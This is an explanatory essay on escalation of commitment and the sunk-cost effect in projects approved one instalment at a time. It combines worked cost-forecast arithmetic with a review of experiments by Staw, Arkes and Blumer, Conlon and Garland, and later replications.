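# Escalation of commitment when requests are approved one instalment at a time

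## How a project can be approved step by step beyond its worth

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since 1976, when Barry Staw published an investment exercise with business students, and economists discuss much of the same behaviour as the sunk-cost fallacy. The famous examples are large projects such as the Concorde airliner, whose development continued long after its economic justification had gone. But a government, company board or investor rarely pays for a long project in one sum. Instead, a requester asks for one instalment of the money, spends it and comes back for more, and an approver grants or refuses each instalment. The requester may be a contractor, a ministry, a start-up or an AI unit, meaning an AI agent or team of agents that does a function in an organisation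 and asks for money, computing power or permissions.

When a project is approved one instalment at a time, an approver can agree to every instalment even though they would have refused the project if told its true full price at the start. Even an approver who ignores past spending and reasons correctly from each forecast can pay far more than the project is worth if the forecasts are too low.

### Two defences of an instalment

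A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. It is the same whether the project continues or stops, so it drops out of any comparison between the two. The comparison should instead include the cost to complete, which is the money still needed to finish. People show the sunk-cost effect when they are more willing to continue because of what they have spent, although the future costs and benefits are the same. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate it with two friends deciding whether to go to a football game in a blizzard. Both would sit in the same snow and watch the same game, but the friend who won a free ticket would rather stay at home, while the one who paid $12 wants to go so as not to waste the money.

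A requester can defend the next instalment with the mistaken argument that too much has been spent to stop. Senator Sasser used it in 1981 to defend the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the south-eastern United States, when he called termination "a serious waste of funds already invested". A requester can also argue that little is left to pay, which is a sound argument if the forecast of the remaining cost is right.

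The money already spent and the savings from not starting over are easy to confuse because they grow together. Every dollar that goes into useful work raises the sum spent and lowers the sum still to pay. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could challenge a plant's licence, since nobody in their right mind would stop the industry then. They call this reasoning irrational, and it is if the executive meant that the spending itself justifies going on. But a half-built plant also costs less to finish than a plant nobody has begun, and a regulator can correctly let it proceed for that reason, so the executive's plan works whether or not the regulator makes a mistake.

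The completion effect is a greater willingness to fund a project because it seems nearly finished, whatever has been spent. It resembles the sound argument for continuing but is not quite the same. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) separated it from the sunk-cost effect by varying the amount spent and the degree of completion independently. In their second experiment, 226 business students read about a research project that had used up $1 million or $9 million and was 10 or 90 percent complete. The amount spent made almost no difference, but the students put the likelihood of authorising the next million at about 58 percent when the project was 90 percent complete and about 40 percent when it was 10 percent complete.

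The students seem to have responded to the percentage completed and not to the money still needed. If progress costs the same throughout, a project that took $1 million to get a tenth of the way needs another $9 million, and one that took $9 million to get equally far needs another $81 million. The students rated the two almost alike, at 40.4 and 38.7. Their answers are therefore hard to defend on the grounds that a project at 90 percent should have little left to pay. These were classroom role-plays with nothing at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real budget office.

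### A project worth 100 that costs 160

Low forecasts can lead an approver to spend more than a project is worth, even without these habits. In a hypothetical example, a project is worth $100 million, but only when finished. Its true cost is $160 million, paid in eight instalments of $20 million. If an honest requester asks for the first $20 million and adds that another $140 million will follow, the approver refuses.

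Now suppose the requester forecasts half the true cost, whether from optimism, inexperience or a deliberate low estimate. The forecast for the whole project is 80, which is less than its worth of 100, so the approver pays the first 20. At each later request, the requester again forecasts half the true remaining cost.

| Request | Spent so far | True cost to complete | Forecast cost to complete | Spent plus forecast |
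|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 140 | 70 | 90 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 110 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 130 |
| 7 | 120 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| 8 | 140 | 20 | 10 | 150 |

The approver compares the forecast cost to complete with the project's value of 100 and approves all eight requests. The first three approvals depend on the forecast, because the true cost to complete would have stopped the project. At the fourth request, 60 has been spent and 100 is still needed, so an approver who knew the true figure would be indifferent. From the fifth request on, an accurate forecast would also lead to approval, because spending at most 80 more would complete a project worth 100. The finished project has cost 160, a loss of 60.

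All of that loss comes from the first three instalments. The last five cost 100 and bring 100. So an inquiry into the late decisions, made when the overrun is public and people are angry about it, will find approvals that were correct when they were given. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, modelled the same effect. They used the time-adjusted rate of return, an accounting measure, to describe how money already spent changes the expected return on the money still to come. In the invented project, leaving time aside, the last instalment of 20 returns five times its cost.

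An approver who keeps old forecasts can find a warning in the table. Between the first request and the second, the requester spent 20, but the forecast cost to complete fell by only 10. If every forecast errs in the same proportion, the work costs twice what the requester thinks. The approver can then double the new forecast of 70 to get 140, and stop with a loss of 20. Past spending matters a great deal here as evidence about the forecaster, but it is still no reason to continue. Real forecasts are noisier, and one bad instalment may be bad luck, but several in a row are hard to explain that way.

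### The general case, and why a review can come too late

Let V be the value of the finished project, C its true total cost, S the amount spent so far, and b the forecast cost to complete divided by the true cost to complete. The projects of interest are those that cost more than they are worth, so C is greater than V.

- The project starts if bC is below V. In the example, half of 160 is 80.
- Once started, it never fails the approver's test, because b(C − S) only gets smaller as S grows.
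- Finishing truly pays once C − S is below V, which means once S has passed C − V.

Suppose a project's true total cost, C, exceeds its value when finished, V. Once the amount spent, S, passes C − V, even an accurate forecast of the remaining cost favours finishing. Finishing the project loses C − V, while stopping before that point loses only S, which is less. The forecast ratio, b, is the forecast cost divided by the true cost, and it limits the possible loss. A project starts only if its forecast cost, bC, is below V, so its loss if finished is below V(1/b − 1). The loss can therefore approach V when forecasts are half the true cost, and 2V when they are a third.

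A common safeguard is to hold a full review when spending reaches the original estimate, bC. If b is at least one half, that review always comes after spending has passed C − V, the point where finishing pays. Because the project started, V is greater than bC, so C − V is less than (1 − b)C, which is no greater than bC. In the example, the review takes place when spending reaches 80, but finishing has paid since spending reached 60. The reviewers may work honestly, discover the true cost to complete, and correctly recommend carrying on.

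Oddly, the safeguard works better when the underestimate is larger. Had the requester forecast a quarter of the true cost, the original estimate would have been 40. When spending reached 40, there would still be 120 to pay for something worth 100, so a review at that point would stop the project in time. When the forecast is less than half the true cost, the review is late if V exceeds (1 − b)C and in time if V is smaller.

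Officials can also move the trigger for a review by setting a new baseline, which is a revised official cost estimate against which later growth is measured. When spending reaches 80, the requester in the example forecasts 40 more, so the revised total is 120. If the approver adopts 120 as the new baseline, recorded growth returns to zero and the next review does not happen until spending reaches 120. By then the true cost to complete is down to 40, and the review comes too late to affect the decision.

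In these cases spending stops at C, because the forecast of the remaining cost shrinks as the work gets done. If the forecast doesn't shrink, spending has no limit. If the requester reports at every request that 80 remains, the approver compares 80 with the project's worth of 100 and pays each time. After n instalments of 20 the approver has spent 20n, but the comparison is the same for every n, and an approver who properly disregards sunk costs has no other test to apply.

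A forecast that never shrinks can also be correct. If each instalment of 20 in a research project has a one-in-four chance of producing the result, regardless of earlier failures, the expected number of further instalments is always four and the expected cost to complete is always 80. With a prize of 100, it is right to continue every time. Yet about 24 percent of such projects will cost more than 100, and about 10 percent more than 160. To an approver, these look just like the project with the dishonest forecast. The approver can only tell them apart by asking why the forecast has not moved, and whether any evidence beyond the requester's word supports the one-in-four chance.

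### Adding a weight on past spending

So far the approver has ignored sunk costs. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) models a biased decision-maker as someone who treats quitting as if it cost λ (lambda) times the money already spent, S. For someone without the bias, λ is zero. In the instalment case, this means the approver continues if the cost to complete the project is below V + λS, where V is the value of the finished project.

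In the invented project, this weight makes no difference while forecasts stay at half the true cost, because the approver agrees to every request. It also cannot get an accurately priced project started, because S is zero at the first request. It matters when the forecast is corrected partway through. If an auditor corrects it after the second instalment, 40 has been spent and 120 remains to be spent. An approver with λ = 0 compares 120 with 100, stops, and loses 40. An approver with λ = 0.6 compares 120 with 100 + 24, continues, and loses 60. Both have the same information and face the same future costs and return, so the additional loss of 20 is due to the weight alone.

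With accurate forecasts, the weighted approver continues once S passes (C − V)/(1 + λ), which is 37.5 for λ = 0.6, compared with 60 for λ = 0. The sunk-cost effect therefore shortens the period in which accurate forecasts can still stop a bad project. In this set-up it is a smaller problem than the low forecast, which led the approver to release the first 40.

The result can be worse when chance is involved. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs $3 as a promotion, and the second costs $4. An unbiased player plays once, for an expected gain of 33 cents, and leaves. A player with λ = 1/3 who loses the first round feels quitting as a loss of $1. The second round has an expected loss of only 67 cents, so the player stays. The whole plan now has an expected loss of 11 cents, although nobody has misstated the odds.

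In a longer construction by the same researchers, losses grow exponentially with the number of steps. Once no prize is possible, each further step costs λ times everything spent so far. If λ is one half and the player has already spent 100, the next steps cost 50, then 75, then 112.5. Each time, the player plans to pay for one more step and then give up, which feels no worse than giving up now. The model assumes that a player who is indifferent continues, so the player pays. The example is contrived, and the growth is exponential because the instalments increase with the losses. With instalments of a fixed size, the losses would grow linearly.

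Economists disagree about whether responding to past spending is an error. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it is rational in a broad range of situations because of the information past spending carries, reputation, or limits on money and time. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely develop a version of the information argument for an investor who no longer remembers all the reasons for starting a project and uses the sum spent as a clue to future profits. High sunk costs can then make the investor more eager to finish, which they call the Concorde effect, or less eager, which they call the pro-rata effect.

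Giving weight to past spending may also offset another weakness. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) describes a person who feels immediate effort at twice its real size and gives past spending a weight of λ = 1/2. The person wants to take a yoga class that requires an effort of 10 and has a long-term reward of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1, plus 2 for the class, and with it the person will skip the class. A deluxe membership costs 4 up front and nothing for the class, and the fear of wasting the 4 is enough to make the person go. Knowing this, the person sensibly buys the deluxe membership.

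None of these arguments makes "we have spent too much to stop" a valid reason in itself. Each relies instead on a reason about the future, whether that is what the spending reveals, how stopping would affect a reputation, or what one will otherwise fail to do. An approver can ask the requester to state that reason and put a figure on it. The definition of the sunk-cost effect used here already excludes such cases because it requires future costs and benefits to be the same.

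### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas assume that benefits come only at completion, that the approver can resell nothing, and that no better use of the money appears. If any of these assumptions is false, stopping usually remains the better choice until later in the project.

If early stages deliver benefits of their own, the approver keeps those benefits after stopping, so only the part of V still to come counts in favour of continuing. If the approver can recover a quarter of past spending by selling equipment or land, continuing means giving up that money, and the amount that must already be spent before finishing is worthwhile rises from 60 to 80. If a rival project appears that delivers the same 100 for 50, finishing the old one is worthwhile only once its remaining cost is below 50, which happens after more than 110 has been spent. A cancellation penalty lowers the threshold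 instead, from 60 to 40 if the contract charges the approver 20 for stopping.

The arithmetic also assumes that everyone agrees on V. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues question this in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, using Expo 86, the Vancouver world's fair that had become a standard case in escalation research. The fair's projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its estimated operating loss came to over $300 million. But the provincial premier, William Bennett, told them in an interview that the fair was meant to bring international attention, tourism, trade and a redeveloped site, which makes V much larger than ticket revenue. In their computer model, a manager keeps updating expected benefits and costs, and the familiar pattern of escalation appears without any decision error.

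The objection is a fair warning against judging approvers by the overrun alone, but it is also convenient for anyone defending an overrun. Benefits such as international attention are hard to measure, and someone who raises V whenever the cost rises can justify any cost. The objection is strongest where the wider goals were on record before the costs rose.

Finally, the requester may be able to influence the true cost as well as report it. Once enough has been spent to make finishing worthwhile, the approver gains from paying anything up to V for the remaining work. In the invented project, an approver who has spent 140 would do better to pay 99 for the last instalment than to abandon the project, even though the work costs only 20. A requester who sees this has little reason to keep costs down near the end. Lewis (1986), in *Reputation and Contractual Performance in Long-Term Projects*,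 gives a related explanation for systematic overruns: neither sponsor nor contractor can credibly commit to a course of action over time, and contractors typically work hard at first to keep costs low, which makes the sponsor more likely to continue. *Cost Overruns in Long Term Projects* reaches a similar result for a sponsor who cannot fix the pay for each task in advance: both cost and pay per task rise as the project nears completion. These theoretical models show that overruns can arise among unbiased people, but not how much of any actual overrun they explain.

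### When paying in stages is sensible

Instalments are useful because they let the approver learn something and stop. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects much like the invented one, in which costs add up, benefits come only at the end, and the funder can always quit. But in their projects nobody knows the benefit at the start, and each stage reduces the uncertainty. They mention a seismographic test in oil exploration. Even if a field looks unprofitable on average, a cheap test is worth buying if it might show that the field is rich, because the funder won't drill after a bad result.

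Roberts and Weitzman's rule can favour starting a project whose expected cost exceeds its expected benefit. Here the benefit follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and C now stands for the expected cost to complete. The funder should continue if C is no greater than the average of a second normal variable, with mean zero and the same standard deviation, over the cases where that variable exceeds μ. For an expected benefit of 100 and an expected cost of 160, the rule favours paying the first instalment once σ is above about 110. When σ exceeds roughly 1.25 times C, it can be right to proceed even if the expected benefit is below zero. These figures depend on assumptions that Roberts and Weitzman chose partly to keep the mathematics manageable, mainly that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the expected cost to complete and that the funder can review the project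 at any moment.

Uncertainty about cost can justify a first stage in the same way. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives the example of a project worth 2.8 when finished. The first phase costs 1 and has an even chance of completing the job. Otherwise, a second phase costs 4. The expected total cost of finishing is 3, more than the project is worth. But the funder will not pay 4 for something worth 2.8, so funding the first phase means paying 1 for an even chance of 2.8, an expected gain of 0.4.

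That gain depends entirely on the approver refusing the second phase. If the requester forecasts the second phase at half its true cost, the approver compares a cost of 2 with a benefit of 2.8 and approves it. A plan that was worth starting then has an expected loss of 0.2, because of the same kind of low forecast that got the invented project started.

Paying an instalment to find something out makes no sense if the approver could find it out for free by waiting. Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty about the difficulty of the work, which only doing the work resolves, from uncertainty about outside prices, which change even if no one invests. Suppose a project worth 3.2 costs 3 today and will cost either 2 or 4 next period, with equal chances. Building now gains 0.2, while waiting and building only if the cost falls gains 0.6 on average.

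Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that when companies describe staged spending as buying an option, the flexibility comes from being able to abandon the project, not from splitting one large payment into several smaller ones. Abandonment is difficult because failure is nearly impossible to prove. A missed technical target shows only that the team did not succeed with the time and money it had, and the team can always propose more of both, or another market for the product. Adner and Levinthal conclude that the funder must rigidly specify the project's scope and the criteria for success in advance. They acknowledge that a company that holds to its criteria will sometimes throw away a promising discovery that nobody had planned for.

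An approver who expects to be unable to stop should take that into account before approving the first instalment. In the slot-machine game, a player who knows about the bias foresees playing the second round after a loss, works out the expected loss of 11 cents, and doesn't play at all. This avoids the expected loss but also gives up a first round that was worth playing. Kleinberg and colleagues find more generally that people who are aware of their bias never start a plan with a negative expected payoff, but they turn down some good ones.

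Formal checkpoints may not be enough to make stopping a project possible. *Stage-Gate Escalation* examines how the former handset maker Sony Ericsson allocated money through a process with a decision gate after each stage, which was meant to keep early commitments small. Early on, uncertainty made a project's business case hard to disprove. Later, when the information to disprove it was easier to get, a growing focus on completion discouraged people from updating the case. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the project received extra attention from the organisation, which appeared to make cancellation less likely.

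## The 1976 investment experiment, the radar plane study and their replications

Only experiments can show how much weight, if any, people give to past spending (the λ of the previous section). Much of the early evidence came from an investment exercise published in 1976 and a set of questionnaires published in 1985. Researchers have since repeated the 1976 exercise several times, with results that often contradict the original.

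### Two divisions and $20 million

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois make financial decisions for an invented company with a consumer division and an industrial division. The first decision gave all of a $10 million research fund to one division. The students then saw five years of results for both divisions and split another $20 million between the two however they chose.

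Staw varied who had made the first decision and how it had turned out. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that another financial officer had chosen it. Each student saw results in which either the chosen division recovered while the other declined, or the reverse.

Students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8 percent of the new money ($13.0 million) when it had done badly and 46.0 percent ($9.2 million) when it had done well. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report these averages in *Escalation Bias* and add that the outcome had less effect on how much students gave when they had inherited the choice. Staw attributed the result to self-justification, in which people put more into their own failing choice because withdrawing would mean admitting a mistake.

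The exercise cannot show whether a larger sunk cost makes people more willing to continue, because the company had spent $10 million on the chosen division in every condition. The students also had to hand out the full $20 million, so a student who had lost faith in both divisions could not refuse to fund them, as an approver considering an instalment can.

The exercise also had no correct answer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students lacked the information to work out the return on either division, so a reasonable person could have favoured either one. A declining division might need research money more than a recovering one. In one of their versions of the exercise, 31 percent of the students wrote afterwards that they had too little information to decide, and in another, 61 percent would have liked more.

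### The radar-blank plane

Arkes and Blumer came closer to the instalment problem by comparing decisions made with and without earlier spending. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that has put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm begins selling a radar-invisible plane that is faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) would spend the last 10 percent of the funds to finish the plane. A separate group of 60 read that an employee had just proposed developing a radar-invisible plane with the company's last $1 million of research funds, when the better plane was already on the market. Ten of them (17 percent) would spend the million.

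The second group might have said no because a plane developed for $1 million sounds like a poor one. Arkes and Blumer checked this by raising the cost of the new proposal to $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 said yes.

The check does not isolate the effect of past spending, because the future costs and benefits differed too. Students who had already spent the money could get a $10 million plane for roughly another $1 million. Students who had spent nothing could get a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million, but not a $10 million plane for $1 million. Some of the difference between 85 and 17 percent may therefore be a sensible response to a bargain. It is hard to say how much, since a plane that is already slower and less economical than its competitor may not be worth even the last million.

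Students who had already invested were also more optimistic. In further groups, they put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among students who had not invested. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism encouraged students to continue or resulted from their decision to continue. If the optimism comes first, an approver can escalate while sincerely comparing only future costs and benefits, because past spending has already raised their estimate of the finished project's value.

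The answers to another of Arkes and Blumer's questions can be explained without any sunk cost, a problem they did not discuss. Students imagined having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, then finding that both were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 (54 percent) chose Michigan, and Arkes and Blumer count this among their purest demonstrations of the sunk-cost effect. But they also told 86 other students that they had won a free choice between the same two trips, and 44 (51 percent) chose Michigan. The more expensive trip was almost as popular when nobody had paid for it, perhaps because students took the price as a sign of quality.

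The same doubt applies to their finding that economics teaching does not help. They put the ski question to students in an economics class and to psychology students who had or had not taken an economics course, and about a third of each group chose Michigan. If the question mostly measures the appeal of a higher price, it cannot show whether economics students have learned to ignore sunk costs.

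### Self-justification or preference

Self-justification should be strongest when people made the first decision themselves and it went badly. Arkes and Blumer tried to weaken it by attributing the plane project to "Acme Airlines" and describing it in the third person. The share of students in favour of finishing fell from 85 to 64 percent, but only 5 percent favoured starting the same project from nothing. Personal involvement may therefore strengthen the effect, but most of the effect remained without it. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (Schoorman and Holahan, 1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, similarly found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that it could occur without them.

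Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, offer a simpler account of why people invest more when they are responsible for the original decision. People who chose the consumer division usually thought it was the better one, whereas a group that inherits the choice includes some people who would have chosen the other division. Those who made the choice themselves will therefore give the consumer division more money on average, even if nobody feels a need to justify the earlier decision. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured these preferences, they found that the preferences accounted for the whole effect of responsibility, both on hypothetical investments and on how long people stuck to a strategy in a task.

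*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), pooled the research on what makes people escalate. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) reports two of its results on this dispute. Preference for the initial decision had a small positive effect on escalation, which Sleesman and colleagues judged too weak to account fully for the effect of responsibility. They also found no difference in escalation between studies in which participants made the first decision themselves and studies that assigned it to them. Neither explanation easily accounts for this second result, because people who made a real choice should have more to justify and a stronger preference.

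The 2023 paper also reports its own experiment, a card game modelled on poker in which players could win real money. In each round, players decided whether to pay for another card or quit, and in some rounds the computer had made the earlier payments for them. Players were more likely to pay again when they had made the earlier payments themselves. This held after accounting for whether players had wanted the earlier investment, and even when they knew that the computer had made the best possible one. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* therefore supports the view that responsibility has an effect beyond that of preference. Unlike in Staw's exercise, the odds in the game can be calculated, so the experimenters could also establish that players made worse decisions when they were responsible for the earlier ones.

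### Avoiding waste and recovering losses

Arkes and Blumer proposed that people show the sunk-cost effect because they dislike appearing wasteful. To test this, they asked students to imagine heating two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, before a friend cancelled and one dinner had to be thrown away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. The effect does no harm in this case, since the dinners are the same.

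In another question, a dislike of waste could lead people to spend less. The owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either new trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a press for $10,000 that is 50 percent faster than the current one and costs about half as much to run. Of those told the money had gone on trucks, 77 percent took the offer, compared with 53 percent of those told it had gone on a press. Buying a second press would make the first look like a waste. An approver could refuse a cheap and better replacement for the same reason.

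A different explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. In this theory each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so people who are already losing will take risks they would otherwise refuse. Arkes and Blumer apply this to the football game in the blizzard. Suppose that a loss of x feels as bad as the square root of x, that sitting in the snow feels like losing $16, and that watching the game is worth 4 on the same scale. For the friend with the free ticket, going gives 4 − √16 = 0, the same as staying at home. The other friend, who paid $9 in this version, chooses to go because going gives 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1, while staying gives −√9 = −3.

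The calculation works only if people add the old loss to the new one. According to the theory, people also find sure losses especially unpleasant, which would favour continuing because stopping makes a possible loss certain.

Experiments that vary only the description of the outcome give this explanation some support. Players in the card game were more likely to keep paying when the experimenters described outcomes as losses instead of gains. But *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* also cites an earlier study in which the description mattered only when participants had little other information about the investment. People who approve real instalments usually have much more information than that.

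### Being nearly finished

The radar-blank plane was both expensive and 90 percent complete, so the students may have wanted to finish it whatever it had cost. In their first experiment, Conlon and Garland gave 582 business students a similar problem about a sonar-scrambling material for submarines, with a budget of $10 million. The students' average likelihood of authorising the next million was 59.8 percent when the project was a tenth complete, 64.2 percent when it was half complete and 72.4 percent when it was nine-tenths complete. Past spending had no clear effect, with averages of 61.9, 68.5 and 65.4 percent after $1 million, $5 million and $9 million had been spent. Their second experiment found a completion effect but no sunk-cost effect.

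Conlon and Garland also asked students how likely they were to commit all the money left in the budget. The average likelihood was 36.9 percent after $1 million of spending and 60.1 percent after $9 million. But the amount left to spend differed too, at $9 million in the first case and $1 million in the second, so the increase was not clearly a sunk-cost effect. In their second experiment, they told students who knew the budget that $9 million remained, regardless of whether the company had spent $1 million or $9 million, and past spending no longer had an effect.

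The completion effect did not depend on bad news. In the first experiment, some students read that a competitor's product was better and others that it was worse, and completion raised willingness to continue in both groups. Students whose project was nearly finished also rated the competitor as less of a threat (57.6 out of 100) than students whose project had barely begun (67.4). The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance. If the effect is real, progress on a project may make an approver less attentive to reasons for stopping it.

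*Too Close to Quit* (1998) extended the work to experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. How close a project was to completion again strongly affected their intentions to invest, and the typical sunk-cost effect did not appear. The paper explains this as goal substitution, in which finishing the project gradually replaces the original aim, such as making a profit, as the work advances.

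These studies may understate the sunk-cost effect. As Conlon and Garland acknowledge, a student who reads that a company has spent $9 million of its $10 million budget but finished only a tenth of the project has good reason to suspect mismanagement. That suspicion could cancel out an irrational attachment to the money already spent, so the two effects can't be separated when the average response doesn't change with spending.

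### Repeating the 1976 exercise

Staw gave Armstrong and colleagues his original case materials, and they adapted the exercise to decisions about advertising and product design. All 365 of their participants made the first choice themselves, because Staw had found the strongest effect among people who did. Some saw five years of results and others saw five quarters. Each then divided $20 million between the divisions, as in Staw's experiment.

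| Decision | Results shown | Share to first choice after bad results | Share to first choice after good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, MBA students | Years | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Years | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Quarters | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Years | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarters | 58.1% | 54.2% |
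| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Participants gave a larger share after bad results in only two of the seven comparisons, and neither difference was statistically significant. The groups had only 11 to 41 people each, so any one comparison could have missed a moderate effect. But across all seven, the average share was about 54 percent after bad results and 55 percent after good ones, whereas Staw had found a difference of almost 19 points. Armstrong and colleagues also cite an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, in which 96 participants gave 46 percent of the money to their own failing choice.

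*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) reports a replication with 365 Polish-speaking participants, who simply put more money into the more promising project. Neither skill with numbers nor a habit of checking one's first intuition predicted who would escalate.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) report the closest replication in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. They preregistered it, used Staw's scenario and measures, and recruited 400 people online in 2018. Participants who had made the first choice gave their division an average of $11.5 million after good results and $8.4 million after bad ones. Those who had inherited the choice gave $9.0 million and $7.0 million.

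The next table compares the two experiments. The percentages are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in the allocations associated with one factor after excluding the variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Having made the first choice | More money, 5.7% | More money, 4.0% |
| Bad results | More money, 7.1% | Less money, 6.7% |
| Extra effect of the two together | More money, 2.3% | Not detected, 0.3% |

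The effect of responsibility was therefore nearly as large as in 1976, while the effect of bad results was about the same size in the opposite direction. The extra effect that self-justification predicts when the two are combined did not appear. A sample of 400 had more than an 80% chance of detecting it at its original size. Carelessness among the online participants is unlikely to explain its absence, because people who ignored the figures would not have favoured the division that was doing well.

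Dhanda and colleagues still read the effect of responsibility as support for self-justification, which is hard to accept because the effect was at least as large after good results, when there was no mistake to justify. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' explanation fits better, since people who prefer a division will give it more money whether its results are good or bad. The most important comparison for escalation is between responsible and other participants after bad results. The difference there was $1.4 million, which Dhanda and colleagues do not list among the significant pairwise differences.

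They also tested whether fear of regret makes people persist, by repeating a 2007 study by Wong and Kwong. The 568 participants imagined a $10 bet that a bus would soon arrive and stated how willing they were to continue it. Their willingness did not depend on whether they had made the bet themselves or on whether they would learn the outcome after withdrawing. Among those who would learn the outcome, people who had made the bet themselves expected more regret if they wrongly withdrew, but also if they wrongly continued, so fear of regret can lead a responsible person to continue or to withdraw.

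### When the money is real

Most of these participants made decisions about imaginary money, and real stakes may reverse the result. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) gave people an initial investment and then let them decide whether to pay more to continue. People were less likely to continue when the initial investment was larger. The researchers did find the usual sunk-cost effect when they used hypothetical scenarios, so the reversal is more likely due to the difference between real and imagined decisions than to an unusual group of participants.

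Negrini and colleagues suggest that risk aversion could produce the reversal if people consider the investment separately from the rest of their wealth. A person who thinks only about the money in the experiment has less of it left after a large first payment, and may be more careful with the remainder. They argue that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, could have the same result. We therefore cannot predict from loss aversion alone whether an approver will escalate or retreat.

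Arkes and Blumer found contrary evidence in one experiment with real money. They randomly assigned buyers of theatre season tickets to pay the normal price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7, and counted how many tickets each person used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. The difference had faded by the last five plays.

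This evidence is useful because the buyers did not know that anyone was studying their attendance, but it is limited. Only 54 people took part, and the early difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance which group will attend more. A sunk-cost effect should also make people who paid $8 attend less than people who paid $13, but those two groups had practically the same attendance. Perhaps a discount of any size made the tickets seem less valuable.

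### Which claims survive

The evidence is strongest for a modest effect of responsibility. It appeared in Staw's original exercise, the large preregistered replication and the card game with real money, but not in the bet about the bus. In the replication, participants who had made the earlier choice themselves gave it about $1.9 million more of the $20 million than those who had not, averaged over good and bad results. An approver who agreed to the first instalments will probably be somewhat more generous than a newcomer, but this may be partly because they honestly believe the project is good.

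Staw's more surprising claim, that people invest more in their own choices because those choices are failing, has not held up as a general rule. The replications found either no difference or a preference for whatever was doing well. Even so, people may not stop bad projects in time. In the 2025 replication, participants responsible for the earlier choice still gave 42 percent of the new money to a division whose results were getting worse while the other improved.

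There is considerable questionnaire evidence for the sunk-cost effect in the strict sense, but some of the best-known questions also changed the future costs or the degree of completion. Negrini and colleagues used real money and found the opposite effect. The experiments therefore give no reliable figure for λ, which could be negative in some settings. Results for the completion effect have been more consistent, among both students and bank managers, but those studies recorded what people said they would do.

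The completion effect is most dangerous when "90 percent complete" is a poor forecast. A requester who reports good progress while the cost to complete stays high gives the approver the same information that made participants in these experiments more willing to pay.

### Reputation and accountability

Stopping a project can also damage approvers' reputations, a risk that most of these experiments leave out. In *Staying the Course* (2022), Dorison, Umphres and Lerner ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants and found that people judge decision-makers who escalate to be more trustworthy. An approver may therefore benefit personally from continuing a failing project, even when the organisation that pays for it loses. Telling approvers to ignore sunk costs would not remove this incentive, because the reward for persisting is still to come.

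A common proposal is to give later decisions to somebody who did not make the first one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) also had mixed results. The 2025 replication suggests there may be a small benefit, since participants who inherited a choice invested less in it. But they also invested less after good results, so a new approver may be too quick to abandon a project that deserves to continue.

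Organisations can instead change what they hold approvers accountable for. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, compared several ways to reduce commitment to a losing course of action, including judging people on how they make a decision rather than on its outcome. This approach is appealing when funding is approved in instalments, because an approver judged only on the final result has a strong incentive to continue a project until it produces a good one.

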